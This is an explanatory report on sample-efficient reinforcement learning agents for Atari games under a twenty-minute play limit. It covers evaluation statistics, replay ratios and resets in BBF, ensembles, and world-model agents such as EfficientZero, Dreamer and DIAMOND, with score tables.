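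The medians varied so much that they could rank two agents in the wrong order. Researchers would need about 50 to 100 runs per game to estimate a median precisely. Small samples also bias the median. For an agent called SPR, the median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03 on average, more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival. The main argument for the IQM is that it needs far fewer runs to detect the same improvement. However, the milestone depends on how many games the agent wins, which the IQM doesn't measure.

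Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval calculated by resampling. If each game has ten runs, a computer draws ten at random from those ten, allowing repeats, and does this separately for every game. It calculates the summary from the drawn runs and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This worked well with ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. The same procedure would work for the number of games won. A careful test of the milestone would resample the novices too, because their average is also an estimate.

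Researchers usually defend using few runs by pointing to the computing time required. With the standard 200 million frames, five runs on each of about fifty games take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics card. Runs limited to twenty minutes of play need far less. *MuDreamer* reports that DreamerV3 takes 5 hours and 20 minutes to use its Atari 100k allowance on Breakout with one graphics card. At that rate, a twenty-minute run would take about an hour to compute, and ten runs on each of 26 games would take about ten days.

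Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an interval around the average shrinks as researchers add runs, however widely the runs differ, so a narrow interval doesn't mean that the runs are similar. When they trained PPO 100 times to swing up a simulated pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed completely, and even the usual band of one standard deviation around the average left those failures out. They suggest reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. They also found large differences between runs on some of the five Atari games they tested with DQN and Rainbow.

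Freeway is prone to this kind of split because the chicken earns nothing until it has crossed the whole road. Agents that never cross stay at zero, while those that cross once can soon match the tester's 29.6. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, DreamerV3 averaged 9.5 over five runs, but it may not have scored close to that in any of them. The milestone's wording doesn't specify whether an agent that beats the novice in six runs out of ten has won the game. The natural reading is to compare averages, but the share of winning runs should be reported with them.

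### Which score to report

Even with plenty of runs, researchers must choose which point in each run to report. The safest choice is the agent's score at the end of training. Some instead report the highest score the agent reached during training, as Tsividis and colleagues did with their human players. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice can matter more than the difference between agents. The agent CURL had seemed better than the older DER, partly because CURL's developers had used a method based on maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published results.

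Picking the best of several runs has a similar effect. SimPLe's best run out of five beat the average human score at six games. Under the milestone's limit, picking the best of five would allow extra play, since five runs of twenty minutes add up to 100 minutes. Choosing the best of several saved versions of an agent also adds play, because the test episodes used to choose between them count as play.

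Published scores for the same agent can differ enough to change whether it beats the tester. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, retrained several agents on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21 and the tester averaged 14.6. STORM had a published score of 11.0 but scored 18.7 in their rerun. DreamerV3 had a published score of −4.0 and scored −5.5 in the rerun, but Peng and colleagues report 17.1 using another programmer's version of it. Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. If an agent is one game short of beating the tester on half the games, the choice of Pong score can decide whether it reaches half.

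The emulator's settings also matter. Without added randomness, an Atari game is deterministic, so the same moves from the same start always produce the same game. An agent could therefore do well by memorising a sequence of moves instead of learning to react to what it sees. To discourage this, many researchers use "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out its new one, usually with a probability of 25%. Kaiser and colleagues ran their main tests without sticky actions, then retrained SimPLe with them and got very similar results on most games, which suggests that SimPLe had not relied on memorised sequences.

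Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action in place of the one it chose, would handicap the agent in a direct comparison with a novice whose joystick works normally. Without them, the game is perfectly repeatable, so the agent can memorise a sequence of actions, while people gain little because they can't reproduce their timing to the frame. Starting each episode from a slightly different position would be a fairer way to prevent memorisation, since it doesn't interfere with the controls. Whichever setting researchers choose, they should use it for both the agent and the human players.

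### When the game doesn't wait

In nearly all of these experiments, the emulator stops while the agent computes. DreamerV3 took 5 hours and 20 minutes to play less than two hours of Breakout, or about 0.19 seconds per decision. At normal speed, the game would have advanced 11 or 12 frames in that time instead of four. The milestone's rules allow these pauses, but a human novice gets none, which makes the contest easier for the agent.

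Most of that computing is learning, which can take place between episodes or in the background, so in principle an agent doesn't need pauses. It is harder to know how well agents learn when they also have to cope with delays. To test this, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that moves a real Atari joystick with small motors while a camera films a 5-inch screen. The game runs in the Arcade Learning Environment on a small computer, not on an original console, and it never pauses. The joystick moves about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, after an image appears, which is similar to a person's reaction time.

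The robot's agent improved at all six games Javed and colleagues tried: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted five and a half hours, more than sixteen times the milestone's twenty-minute limit. They report the average reward per step over the whole run, and their set-up gives a reward of +1 for every gain in points, whatever its size, so their results can't be converted into human-normalised scores.

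They also found that small physical differences matter. When they moved a trained agent to a second robot of identical design, the agent did worse at every game. In Pong, it moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. Scores from a paused emulator may depend on more precise timing than robots or people can achieve.

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a cheaper system in which an agent watches a second computer's screen through a camera and plays by sending it keystrokes. They trained DQN directly on this system, and it reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps, which would be 46 hours of play even at one frame per step. This shows that learning in real time is feasible, but DQN learns slowly, so the result gives little idea of how quickly a better agent could learn. Neither team has compared an agent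 with novices after twenty minutes.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Agents that do best with unlimited play are often poor at learning quickly. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (AAAI 2026), Korkmaz tested seven relatives of DQN on Atari 100k and also trained agents for the full 200 million frames. Three of the seven, C51, QRDQN and IQN, learn the whole range of rewards that might follow an action instead of just the average. They had done well in long training, but after 100,000 steps their median scores were 0.09, 0.08 and 0.05. The dueling network, a simpler design from 2016, had a median of 0.23.

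Korkmaz argues that a more flexible learner can eventually represent a game more accurately but needs more data to do so, while a simpler one levels off sooner and at a lower level. The paper proves that, for a simplified kind of learner and some sets of problems, the less flexible learner must perform better when experience is scarce but worse once it is plentiful. The proof doesn't establish where the two performance curves cross in any Atari game. SimPLe followed the same pattern in practice. It was well ahead of PPO at 100,000 steps and level with it at 500,000.

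The paper's main criticism is of how researchers chose baselines. Developers of fast learners often compared them with versions of Rainbow, assuming that the best agent after long training would also be the best after short training. DrQ, an agent built on the dueling network, was reported to have an 82% advantage over a version of Rainbow adapted to small training budgets. Korkmaz found that DrQ's advantage over the plain dueling network was 11%, and that it fell behind that network when judged by the lower DrQ scores from Agarwal and colleagues' rerun.

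The evidence for the dueling network is less clear than the medians suggest. Its mean score was 0.29, slightly below C51 at 0.31 and another old design, Double DQN, at 0.32. Korkmaz also gave all seven agents the settings that DrQ's developers had used. Since DrQ contains a dueling network, those settings may have suited that design better than the others.

Because of such reversals, leading on Atari 100k is weak evidence that an agent would lead after 200 million frames. The milestone's budget of 18,000 steps is less than a fifth of the benchmark's, and the order of agents could differ there too. Each agent's score at 18,000 steps would be the most direct evidence, and researchers could read it from the learning curves they already record.

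## Agents that reuse each moment of play many times

An agent limited to twenty minutes of play can still train on those twenty minutes for as long as its designers like. DQN reused each step of play little, but its most sample-efficient successors train on each step hundreds of times. Much of the research behind them has aimed to prevent the damage this causes.

### The Q-learning update

DQN and its relatives are called value-based agents because they choose actions by estimating the reward that will follow. Researchers write the estimate for action a on screen s as Q(s, a), and correct it with a rule known as Q-learning:

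new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next screen, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action on that screen. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α controls how much each update changes the estimate.

Suppose the figure in Frostbite jumps onto a white floe. Atari agents commonly treat any gain in points as a reward of 1, so r is 1. Say the agent's estimate for this jump was 2.0 and its best estimate on the next screen is 3.0. If γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the old estimate was 1.97 below the target. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that difference, to 2.197.

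Most of the target in this example is another of the agent's estimates, which may also be wrong. Each update also spreads the effect of a reward back by only one step, so it takes many updates for the bonus for entering a finished igloo to affect the estimates for the jumps that built it.

DQN stores its estimates in a neural network instead of a table. An update adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to move that output toward the target. This also changes the estimates for similar screens. DQN calculates the targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, so that they don't shift with every update.

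The agent records its play in a replay buffer, where each entry contains a screen, the action taken, the reward and the next screen. DQN draws 32 entries at random for every update. It makes one update for every four steps of play, a replay ratio of 0.25, so it uses each entry about eight times. With the same number of entries per update, an agent with a replay ratio of 8 uses each entry about 256 times.

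An old entry remains useful because the estimate for its next screen keeps improving. In the Frostbite example, if that estimate later rises from 3.0 to 5.0, the target for the same jump becomes 5.95. The agent can then learn more from a jump it made several minutes ago without playing further.

### Why more updates stop helping

Raising the replay ratio as far as the computing budget allows can make an agent worse. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) tested higher replay ratios on Atari 100k and other tasks, and found that an ordinary agent's performance fell as the ratio rose.

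Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to the agent's earliest experience. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, updating it 100,000 times on its first 100 steps before letting it train normally. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps. A high replay ratio has a milder version of the same effect, because the agent makes many updates before it has seen much of the game.

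An agent that plays badly also collects poor data, so Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the data in the buffer was causing the failure. They took an agent that was failing at nine updates per step and gave its buffer to a new, untrained copy, which learned quickly. This showed that the data was good enough to learn from, but the original agent's network had lost the ability to use it.

To remedy this, they reset the last layers of the network to random values at regular intervals and kept the buffer. The agent's performance drops after each reset, then usually recovers within a few thousand steps because the agent can relearn from everything in the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well seriously hurt performance.

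Besides overfitting to early data, networks gradually lose their plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. In 2023, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues argued in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* that a high replay ratio uses up this ability before the agent has collected enough experience. They therefore reset network parameters more often at higher replay ratios.

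Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, looked for evidence of this inside the network. Using absolute values, they divided the largest weight in each layer by the layer's 99th-percentile weight. This ratio grew faster at higher replay ratios, which means a few weights were coming to dominate their layers. The problem was worst in the layers that turn features extracted from the screen into estimates.

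The best replay ratio also depended on the game. Chen and colleagues tried ratios from 1 to 8 on four games. Performance on Bank Heist kept improving up to 8, while performance on Breakout peaked at a low ratio and then declined. Using one setting for every game, as DQN's designers did, therefore requires a compromise.

### From data-efficient Rainbow to self-prediction

The first step toward today's agents was to change the settings of an existing one, Rainbow. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) compared Rainbow, which replayed its real experience, with SimPLe, which practised in a learned simulation. The paper's version, data-efficient Rainbow (DER), used settings suited to short training, including a replay ratio of 1. DrQ then added image augmentation, which makes small random changes to the stored screens, such as shifting them by a few pixels. The best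 action rarely depends on such a shift, so the agent gets several training examples from one screen and is less likely to memorise exact pixels.

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) introduced SPR, which gave the agent something to learn besides the score. An encoder, the first part of the network, converts each screen into a list of numbers called a representation. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a second component uses this representation and the agent's action to predict the next screen's representation. This component then repeats the process for several steps, using each prediction and the next action to predict the following representation.

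When the agent trains on a stored stretch of play, it already has the later screens. A separate target encoder converts them into representations, and training pushes the agent's predictions toward these representations, using cosine similarity as the measure. Because SPR compares representations, it never has to redraw the screen. It also learns from steps that earn no points, which are the majority in most games. In Frostbite, for example, a second without a jump earns nothing but still shows how the ice floes move.

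Resets improved scores further. Nikishin and colleagues reset only SPR's final layer, every 20,000 steps. This raised its IQM from 0.38 to 0.48 with the best settings for each version. At four updates per step, the gain was over 40%. D'Oro and colleagues also partly reset the earlier layers, and their agent, SR-SPR, could use replay ratios of up to 16 without getting worse.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) compares these agents with the one it introduces, BBF, after 100,000 steps of play on each of the 26 games.

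| Agent | Main change | IQM | Games above the tester, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | Rainbow with new settings | 0.18 | 2 |
| DrQ | Image augmentation | 0.28 | 3 |
| SPR | Self-prediction | 0.34 | 6 |
| SR-SPR | Resets and a high replay ratio | 0.63 | 9 |
| BBF | Larger network and new schedules | 1.05 | 12 |

All five had the same amount of play, so the nearly sixfold rise in IQM came entirely from how they learned from it.

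### BBF piece by piece

BBF is SR-SPR with a much larger network and several changes that let the agent benefit from it.

BBF replaces DQN's three image-processing layers with a 15-layer network and makes each layer four times its standard width, for a total of about 39 million weights. Size alone did not help SR-SPR, which did best at one to two times the standard width. Its performance collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged it further.

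Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, suggest why a larger network can help an agent that learns from its own estimates. They trained simulated robots and found that small networks produced poor targets, the estimates the agent learns from. A second network trained only to copy those targets also made large errors on steps it had not seen, even when it was much bigger. Enlarging the network that produced the targets improved them.

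BBF has a replay ratio of 8, meaning it makes eight updates per step, or about 800,000 over the Atari 100k allowance. SR-SPR can use a ratio of up to 16, but Schwarzer and colleagues chose 8 for BBF to limit the computation its larger network requires. At every replay ratio they tried, BBF's IQM was about 0.45 higher than SR-SPR's.

Every 40,000 updates, BBF resets its final layers completely and moves the weights of its image-processing layers halfway toward new random values. SR-SPR moves them only a fifth of the way. At a replay ratio of 8, a reset comes every 5,000 steps, or about five and a half minutes of play. At a ratio of 2, the first reset would come after 22 minutes, so a run that stopped at the milestone's limit would never reach it. An agent's score may be unusually low just after a reset, so the timing also affects when to test it.

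**The return length.** An agent can pass rewards back faster if it adds up the actual rewards from the next n steps before relying on an estimate. With n = 3, the target is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ × max Q, where max Q is estimated from the screen three steps later. A large n speeds up early learning but makes the target depend more on what the agent did at the time, including its mistakes. BBF starts with n = 10 after each reset and reduces it to 3 over the next 10,000 updates.

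BBF raises the discount factor, γ, from 0.97 to 0.997 on the same schedule. At 0.97, a reward loses half its weight for every 23 steps of delay, or 1.5 seconds of play. At 0.997, this takes 231 steps, or about 15 seconds. The agent therefore learns first from the immediate consequences of its actions and later from longer-term ones.

**Weight decay** shrinks the network's weights slightly with each update, which discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in a small buffer. It helped more at the higher replay ratio, where overfitting is a greater risk.

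Schwarzer and colleagues tested these choices by removing or reversing them one at a time, with 15 runs per game. Performance fell substantially without self-prediction, and resets were clearly important too. A return length fixed at 3 or at 10 was worse than a shrinking one, and a fixed discount factor was worse than a rising one. The target network, which DrQ and SPR had done without, was essential for a network this large. Removing Rainbow's method of exploring by adding noise to the network did not hurt BBF's performance, and it made each pass through the network take far less computation.

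*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as BBF's most important component, followed by the replay ratio, the resets and the shrinking return length. The ranking shows how much the finished agent depends on each component, but the gains don't simply add up, since the larger network made SR-SPR worse.

There was also a risk that the design suited only the 26 games its developers had worked on. They repeated the tests on 29 others, at a replay ratio of 2, and most of the design choices helped even more there, although these games were considerably harder for both BBF and DQN. Across all 55 games, with sticky actions, BBF's performance after two hours of play roughly matched DQN's after hundreds of hours.

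BBF's IQM of 1.045 is an average over 50 runs per game, far more than usual. Schwarzer and colleagues call this score superhuman, but the median was 0.92 and BBF beat the tester on 12 of the 26 games. It narrowly lost Bank Heist, 733 points to 753, and its wins at Chopper Command and Up'n Down were almost as close.

A run at a replay ratio of 8 uses less than two hours of play and takes about ten hours on half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. SR-SPR at its highest replay ratio needs a similar amount of computing. At about five GPU-hours per run, five runs on each of the 26 games would take 650 GPU-hours. A university laboratory could manage this, and it would be trivial for the well-funded lab that the survey's respondents were asked to imagine.

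### Ensembles and other agents of 2026

BBF also stops benefiting from a larger network at some point. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) made its network another five times wider, with about 210 million weights, and its IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72. When they instead used about 195 million weights in total for five separate BBF networks, the IQM rose to 0.96.

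Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, averages the five networks' estimates to choose actions and calculate targets. This helps because the maximum in the Q-learning update tends to select overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 3, but the agent estimates them at 2.5 and 3.5. The update uses 3.5, and later updates pass the error back to earlier screens. Averaging the networks' estimates for each action brings the result closer to 3, provided the networks make different mistakes. Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore gave each network its own replay buffer, its own priorities for sampling from it and its own self-prediction component. They removed the target network and another of BBF's safeguards against overestimation, since averaging serves the same purpose.

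All three agents had five runs on each of the 26 games, at a replay ratio of 2. MeanQ-BBF did better than BBF on 15 games, but some of the differences between them could easily be chance. On Kangaroo, for example, MeanQ-BBF averaged 2,497 points and BBF 5,344, but the standard deviation between runs was around 3,000 for both. MeanQ-BBF's published average was above the tester's score on ten games, and BBF's was on nine. The single enlarged network also beat the tester on ten, despite its much lower IQM, so the ensemble's improvement hardly affects the count that matters for the milestone.

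The ensemble needed about eight times as much computing as BBF. Each of its five networks uses estimates from all five to compute its targets, which takes 25 evaluations where BBF needs one. Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 quadruples the number of updates and requires roughly four times as much computing, and BBF's published IQM at that setting is higher than the ensemble's. More updates therefore look like a better first use of extra computing than an ensemble. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect the ensemble to benefit from a higher replay ratio too, but they lacked the resources to test it.

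Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches, using 16 networks and a replay ratio of 4, and reset a layer only when its largest weights became too dominant. They also identified a loop that can inflate estimates. Consecutive screens look almost the same, so a reward that raises the estimate for an action on one screen also raises it on the next. The update may then select that action on the next screen and raise the first estimate again. If the agent keeps replaying one such step, with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate climbs toward 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

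To break the loop, they changed how their agent calculates the target for a rewarded step, so that it cannot assume it will repeat the action that earned the reward. The rule is crude, since repeating the action is sometimes correct. It clearly helped in Alien, where rewards are frequent, but made little difference or did slight harm in the other three games they tested.

The complete agent has an IQM of 1.07, which is too close to BBF's published 1.045 to establish which is better. The agent beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games, more than half, but it had over five times as much play as the milestone allows. Some of the wins were narrow, such as 772 points to 753 at Bank Heist.

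Other researchers have changed what the agent predicts. In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) train the network to predict the next screen instead of a representation of it. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines both kinds of prediction. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which predicting representations worked better when the input contained distractions, while predicting the input itself worked better when rewards were rare.

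Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on larger amounts of play. The agent separates the effect of its own actions on a result from the effect of chance. Across 47 games, it needed only 20 million frames to match the performance Rainbow reached after 200 million, but 20 million frames are still about 93 hours of play per game.

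### Exchanging computation for play

These agents buy part of their sample efficiency with computation. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the rate of exchange on simulated robots. They found that the amount of play D needed to reach a given score depends on the replay ratio σ roughly as follows:

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β / σ)^α

The constants β and α depend on the task and the score, and α is not the learning rate from the Q-learning update. D_min is the least play the agent needs, however many updates it makes. As an invented example, suppose D_min is 20,000 steps, β is 80,000 and α is 1. An agent with a replay ratio of 1 then needs 100,000 steps and 100,000 updates. At a ratio of 8 it needs 30,000 steps and 240,000 updates, which is 70% less play but 2.4 times as many updates. Doubling the ratio again saves only 5,000 more steps and takes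 160,000 more updates. This agent would need at least 20,000 steps at any replay ratio, which is more than the milestone's 18,000.

Rybkin and colleagues fitted this formula to robot control tasks, and its constants could be very different for Atari games. The formula also assumes that designers adjust other settings for each replay ratio, because more updates can otherwise do harm.

How much extra updates help depends on the experience in the buffer. In one of Nikishin and colleagues' robot tasks, the buffer already held useful experience, because the agent had reached its goal in about 2% of its attempts, but it learned nothing from them until the researchers added resets. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, BBF averaged 41 points after two hours, compared with 25 for random play. An agent that has hardly ever scored has almost no rewards to replay, so it needs a better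 way of finding them before extra updates can help much.

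## Agents that learn a model of the game

BBF learns to predict the next screen's representation, but only to improve its encoder, and it never uses the predictions to choose a move. Other agents learn a world model, a network that takes the current screen and an action and predicts what will happen next in the game. They either use this model to look ahead before each move or practise inside it. Neither counts as play under the milestone's rules.

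*Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) traces the idea of practising inside a model to Dyna, a system that Richard Sutton described in 1991. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that if the model closely reproduces the game, the agent needs real play only to build and correct the model, and can do its trial and error inside it.

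### The training loop

The agent first plays the real game and stores the screens, actions and rewards. It then trains the world model on everything stored so far, until the model can predict the next screen, the reward and whether the game has ended. The model generates imagined play by starting from a stored screen, predicting what follows an action, and using each prediction as the starting point for the next. The agent uses this imagined play to improve its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. It then returns to the real game with the improved policy and repeats the cycle.

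According to the survey *World Models* (2026), SimPLe collected 6,400 screens of real play in each cycle, one per step, and trained its policy on 16,000 imagined sequences. Since 6,400 steps take about seven minutes at normal speed, SimPLe could complete fewer than three cycles within the milestone's limit, which helps to explain its poor scores after 22 minutes.

Errors in the model tend to compound. If the model puts the ball in Pong slightly too high, the next prediction starts from the wrong position, and after enough steps the imagined game no longer resembles the real one. Most designs therefore keep imagined sequences short and start each from a real screen.

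### Searching ahead with EfficientZero

MuZero, the DeepMind agent that trained on 20 billion frames, uses its model to plan. It uses one neural network to convert the screen into a list of numbers called a latent state, and its other networks work only with these states. One predicts the next state and reward for a given action, another suggests promising actions, and a third estimates a state's value, the future reward the agent can expect from it.

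Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible futures, with a state at each node and an action on each branch. It repeatedly walks down the tree from the current state, choosing at each node the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the action's value, P(s, a) is the probability the policy network assigns to it, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it from that node, and N(s) is the total for all actions there. The factor c grows slowly with N(s). In an invented example with c = 1, the search has tried jumping left eight times, with Q = 2.0 and P = 0.7, and jumping right once, with Q = 1.8 and P = 0.3. Left scores 2.0 + 0.7 × 3/9 = 2.23, and right scores 1.8 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 2.25. The search tries right next, although left has the higher estimate, because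 it has tried right far less often.

When the search reaches an action it has not tried, the model predicts the result, the value network estimates the future reward, and the search updates its estimates for the actions that led there. After a fixed number of tries, the actions the search has tried most often are usually better choices than those the policy network rates highest, so the agent trains the policy network to imitate the search.

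MuZero did poorly with little experience. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that its mean score on Atari 100k was 0.56 and its median 0.23. The paper also introduces EfficientZero, a version of MuZero with three changes, which reached a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09.

The most important change Ye and colleagues made was to add a consistency loss, which gives the model more to learn from. MuZero trains its model only through predictions of reward, value and policy. Where points are rare, the reward is nearly always zero, so a model can predict it almost perfectly without representing the ball or the ice floes. Value estimates are also unreliable until the agent has found some rewards. The consistency loss, which works much like SPR's self-prediction, penalises any mismatch between the state the model predicts and the state the encoder produces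 from the actual next screen. A state consists of at least a few hundred numbers, so every step of play supplies hundreds of corrections.

Unlike SPR, EfficientZero also plans with the predictions, so errors in them directly affect its moves. Without the consistency loss, its mean score fell to 0.88 and its median to 0.34. To see what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw the screen from the latent states. The network could redraw the current screen whether or not the agent had trained with the consistency loss, but it could redraw predicted screens only if the agent had.

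EfficientZero also changes how rewards are predicted. If a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, it is easy to foresee a lost point but hard to tell exactly which step it will be lost on. MuZero predicts the reward of each step separately and adds them up, while EfficientZero predicts the running total directly, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix. When they compared the two methods on the same recorded Pong games, predicting individual rewards fitted the training games better but did much worse on games held back for testing. Without the value prefix, EfficientZero's median was 0.55.

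The last change deals with outdated experience, since recorded rewards reflect the mistakes the agent was making at the time. EfficientZero uses fewer recorded rewards for older play and estimates the rest by running a new search with its current policy. In Up'n Down, this reduced the average error in the value targets for the earliest play from 0.66 to 0.57. Without this change, the agent's median human-normalized score was 0.84.

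EfficientZero beat the tester at 14 of the 26 games in 2021, two years before BBF did so at 12, although it had only three training runs per game. One of its weakest results was in Private Eye, where it had the same trouble as BBF and scored only 97 points. The consistency loss trains the model to predict how the screen changes, but not where an unseen reward might be, so the search has no reward to plan toward.

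### EfficientZero V2

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapted EfficientZero to also control robots, whose joints can move by any amount. The new agent's search samples a limited number of actions, partly at random and partly by the policy's preferences, tries them all, and repeatedly drops the weaker ones. This takes fewer tries per move than EfficientZero's search.

Wang and colleagues also changed how the agent estimates the value of old experience. For each path through the search tree, EfficientZero V2 adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value of the state at its end, then averages these sums. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the error of this average that shrinks to zero as the model becomes exact, but their proof also shows that a bad model can make the estimate much worse. The agent therefore relies on recorded rewards instead early in training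 and for recent play.

EfficientZero V2 has a mean human-normalized score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 on Atari 100k, and by its published scores it beats the human tester at 15 games. Four games, Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix and Boxing, account for over 60% of the sum of its normalized scores. It scored zero at Freeway, where the first version averaged 21.8.

### Practising in imagination with Dreamer

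Dreamer agents use the model to generate imagined play, train a policy on that play, and then use the policy directly in the real game. They do not search before each move, so choosing a move takes little computation.

*When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out the main parts of the world model in DreamerV3, the version most researchers compare against:

- memory: h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))
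- encoder: z(t), drawn from q(z | h(t), x(t))
- predictor: ẑ(t), drawn from p(z | h(t))

The latent state has two parts, a memory h and a code z. The memory summarises what has happened so far, which matters because a single screen does not show which way the ball is moving. The code describes the present screen x using 32 variables, each with 32 possible values, for a total of 160 bits. The encoder computes z from the screen, while the predictor predicts it from h alone. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward, whether the game continues, and the screen itself.

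Training teaches the model to reconstruct the screen and to predict the reward and the end of the game. It also brings the predictor's output, ẑ, and the encoder's output, z, closer together. Once ẑ is accurate enough, the model can use it in place of z and no longer needs the screen.

This makes imagined play possible. As *MuDreamer* explains, each imagined sequence starts from a state in the replay buffer. The policy chooses an action, the memory updates, the predictor supplies the next code, and the reward network supplies the points. The model doesn't have to draw any screens. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps at a time, or one second of play. In Frostbite, that may be long enough for a jump to land, but it is far too short to build an igloo. So a second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come after the sequence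 ends.

The agent compares the return from each imagined action with the critic's estimate for the state in which it took that action. If the estimate was 3 and the return was 4, the agent becomes more likely to take that action, and if the return was 2, it becomes less likely to. Training also moves the critic's estimates toward the returns. Wang and colleagues suggest that even 15 steps may be too many, because the model's errors can accumulate from step to step.

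### Transformers and diffusion

Later designs mostly change how the model makes its predictions. STORM keeps Dreamer's layout but replaces the memory network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. IRIS converts each screen into a short string of symbols from a learned vocabulary, and a transformer predicts the next screen symbol by symbol, much as a language model continues a text.

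Compression of this kind can lose small details that matter to the score. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from IRIS's imagined play. In Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy, and into a reward again within four frames. Only a few pixels were wrong, but an agent trained on these frames gets contradictory feedback about what to touch.

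DIAMOND predicts full images with diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In training, it adds random noise to the real next frame and learns to recover the clean frame from the noisy one, given the preceding frames and actions. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in three steps. One step was enough for Breakout, where the next frame is predictable. In Boxing, the opponent may move in several directions, and a single step produced a blurred average of the possible moves. With several steps, the model produced a frame showing one of these moves.

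DIAMOND scored 3,699 at Asterix against 854 for IRIS, and it also did better at Breakout and Road Runner, two other games in which IRIS drew details inconsistently. The two agents learn their policies in similar ways, so DIAMOND's better images are a plausible cause. But they do not help in every game, and at Battle Zone DIAMOND scored 4,702 against 13,074 for IRIS.

Drawing every frame also takes a lot of computing. On an A100 processor, a DIAMOND run takes 98 hours and an IRIS run 168, while a STORM run takes seven, according to figures collected by Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) in *JEDI*. Their agent applies diffusion to a compact latent state instead of the image, which cuts the time to 38 hours with a mean score similar to DIAMOND's. For each game, they report the better result from two training settings, which would count as extra play under the milestone's rules.

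*DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes movement by adding a second encoder to DreamerV3 that receives only the pixels that have changed since the last frame and their surroundings. A one-pixel ball contributes almost nothing to the error in redrawing a whole screen, but it stands out in an image of what has moved.

The event-aware models of Peng and colleagues learn to predict the screen and where on it a significant change will occur. Training skips the prediction of changes when a large part of the screen changes at once, as when a new scene appears, because such a change reveals little about how objects move. The method can be added to existing agents, and it raised DreamerV3's mean by 0.14 and that of Simulus, another agent that predicts symbols, by 0.21. The improved Simulus, called EASimulus, has the highest published mean and median among the 2026 agents that practise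 in imagination without searching ahead.

### Means, medians and wins

The agents' scores after 100,000 steps on each of the 26 games are as follows.

| Agent | Use of the model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero (rerun by Ye and colleagues) | Search | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Search | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Search | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| IRIS (2023) | Imagined practice | 1.05 | 0.29 |
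| STORM (2023) | Imagined practice | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| DreamerV3 (revised scores) | Imagined practice | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Imagined practice | 1.46 | 0.37 |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | Imagined practice | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| EASimulus (2026) | Imagined practice | 1.82 | 0.77 |

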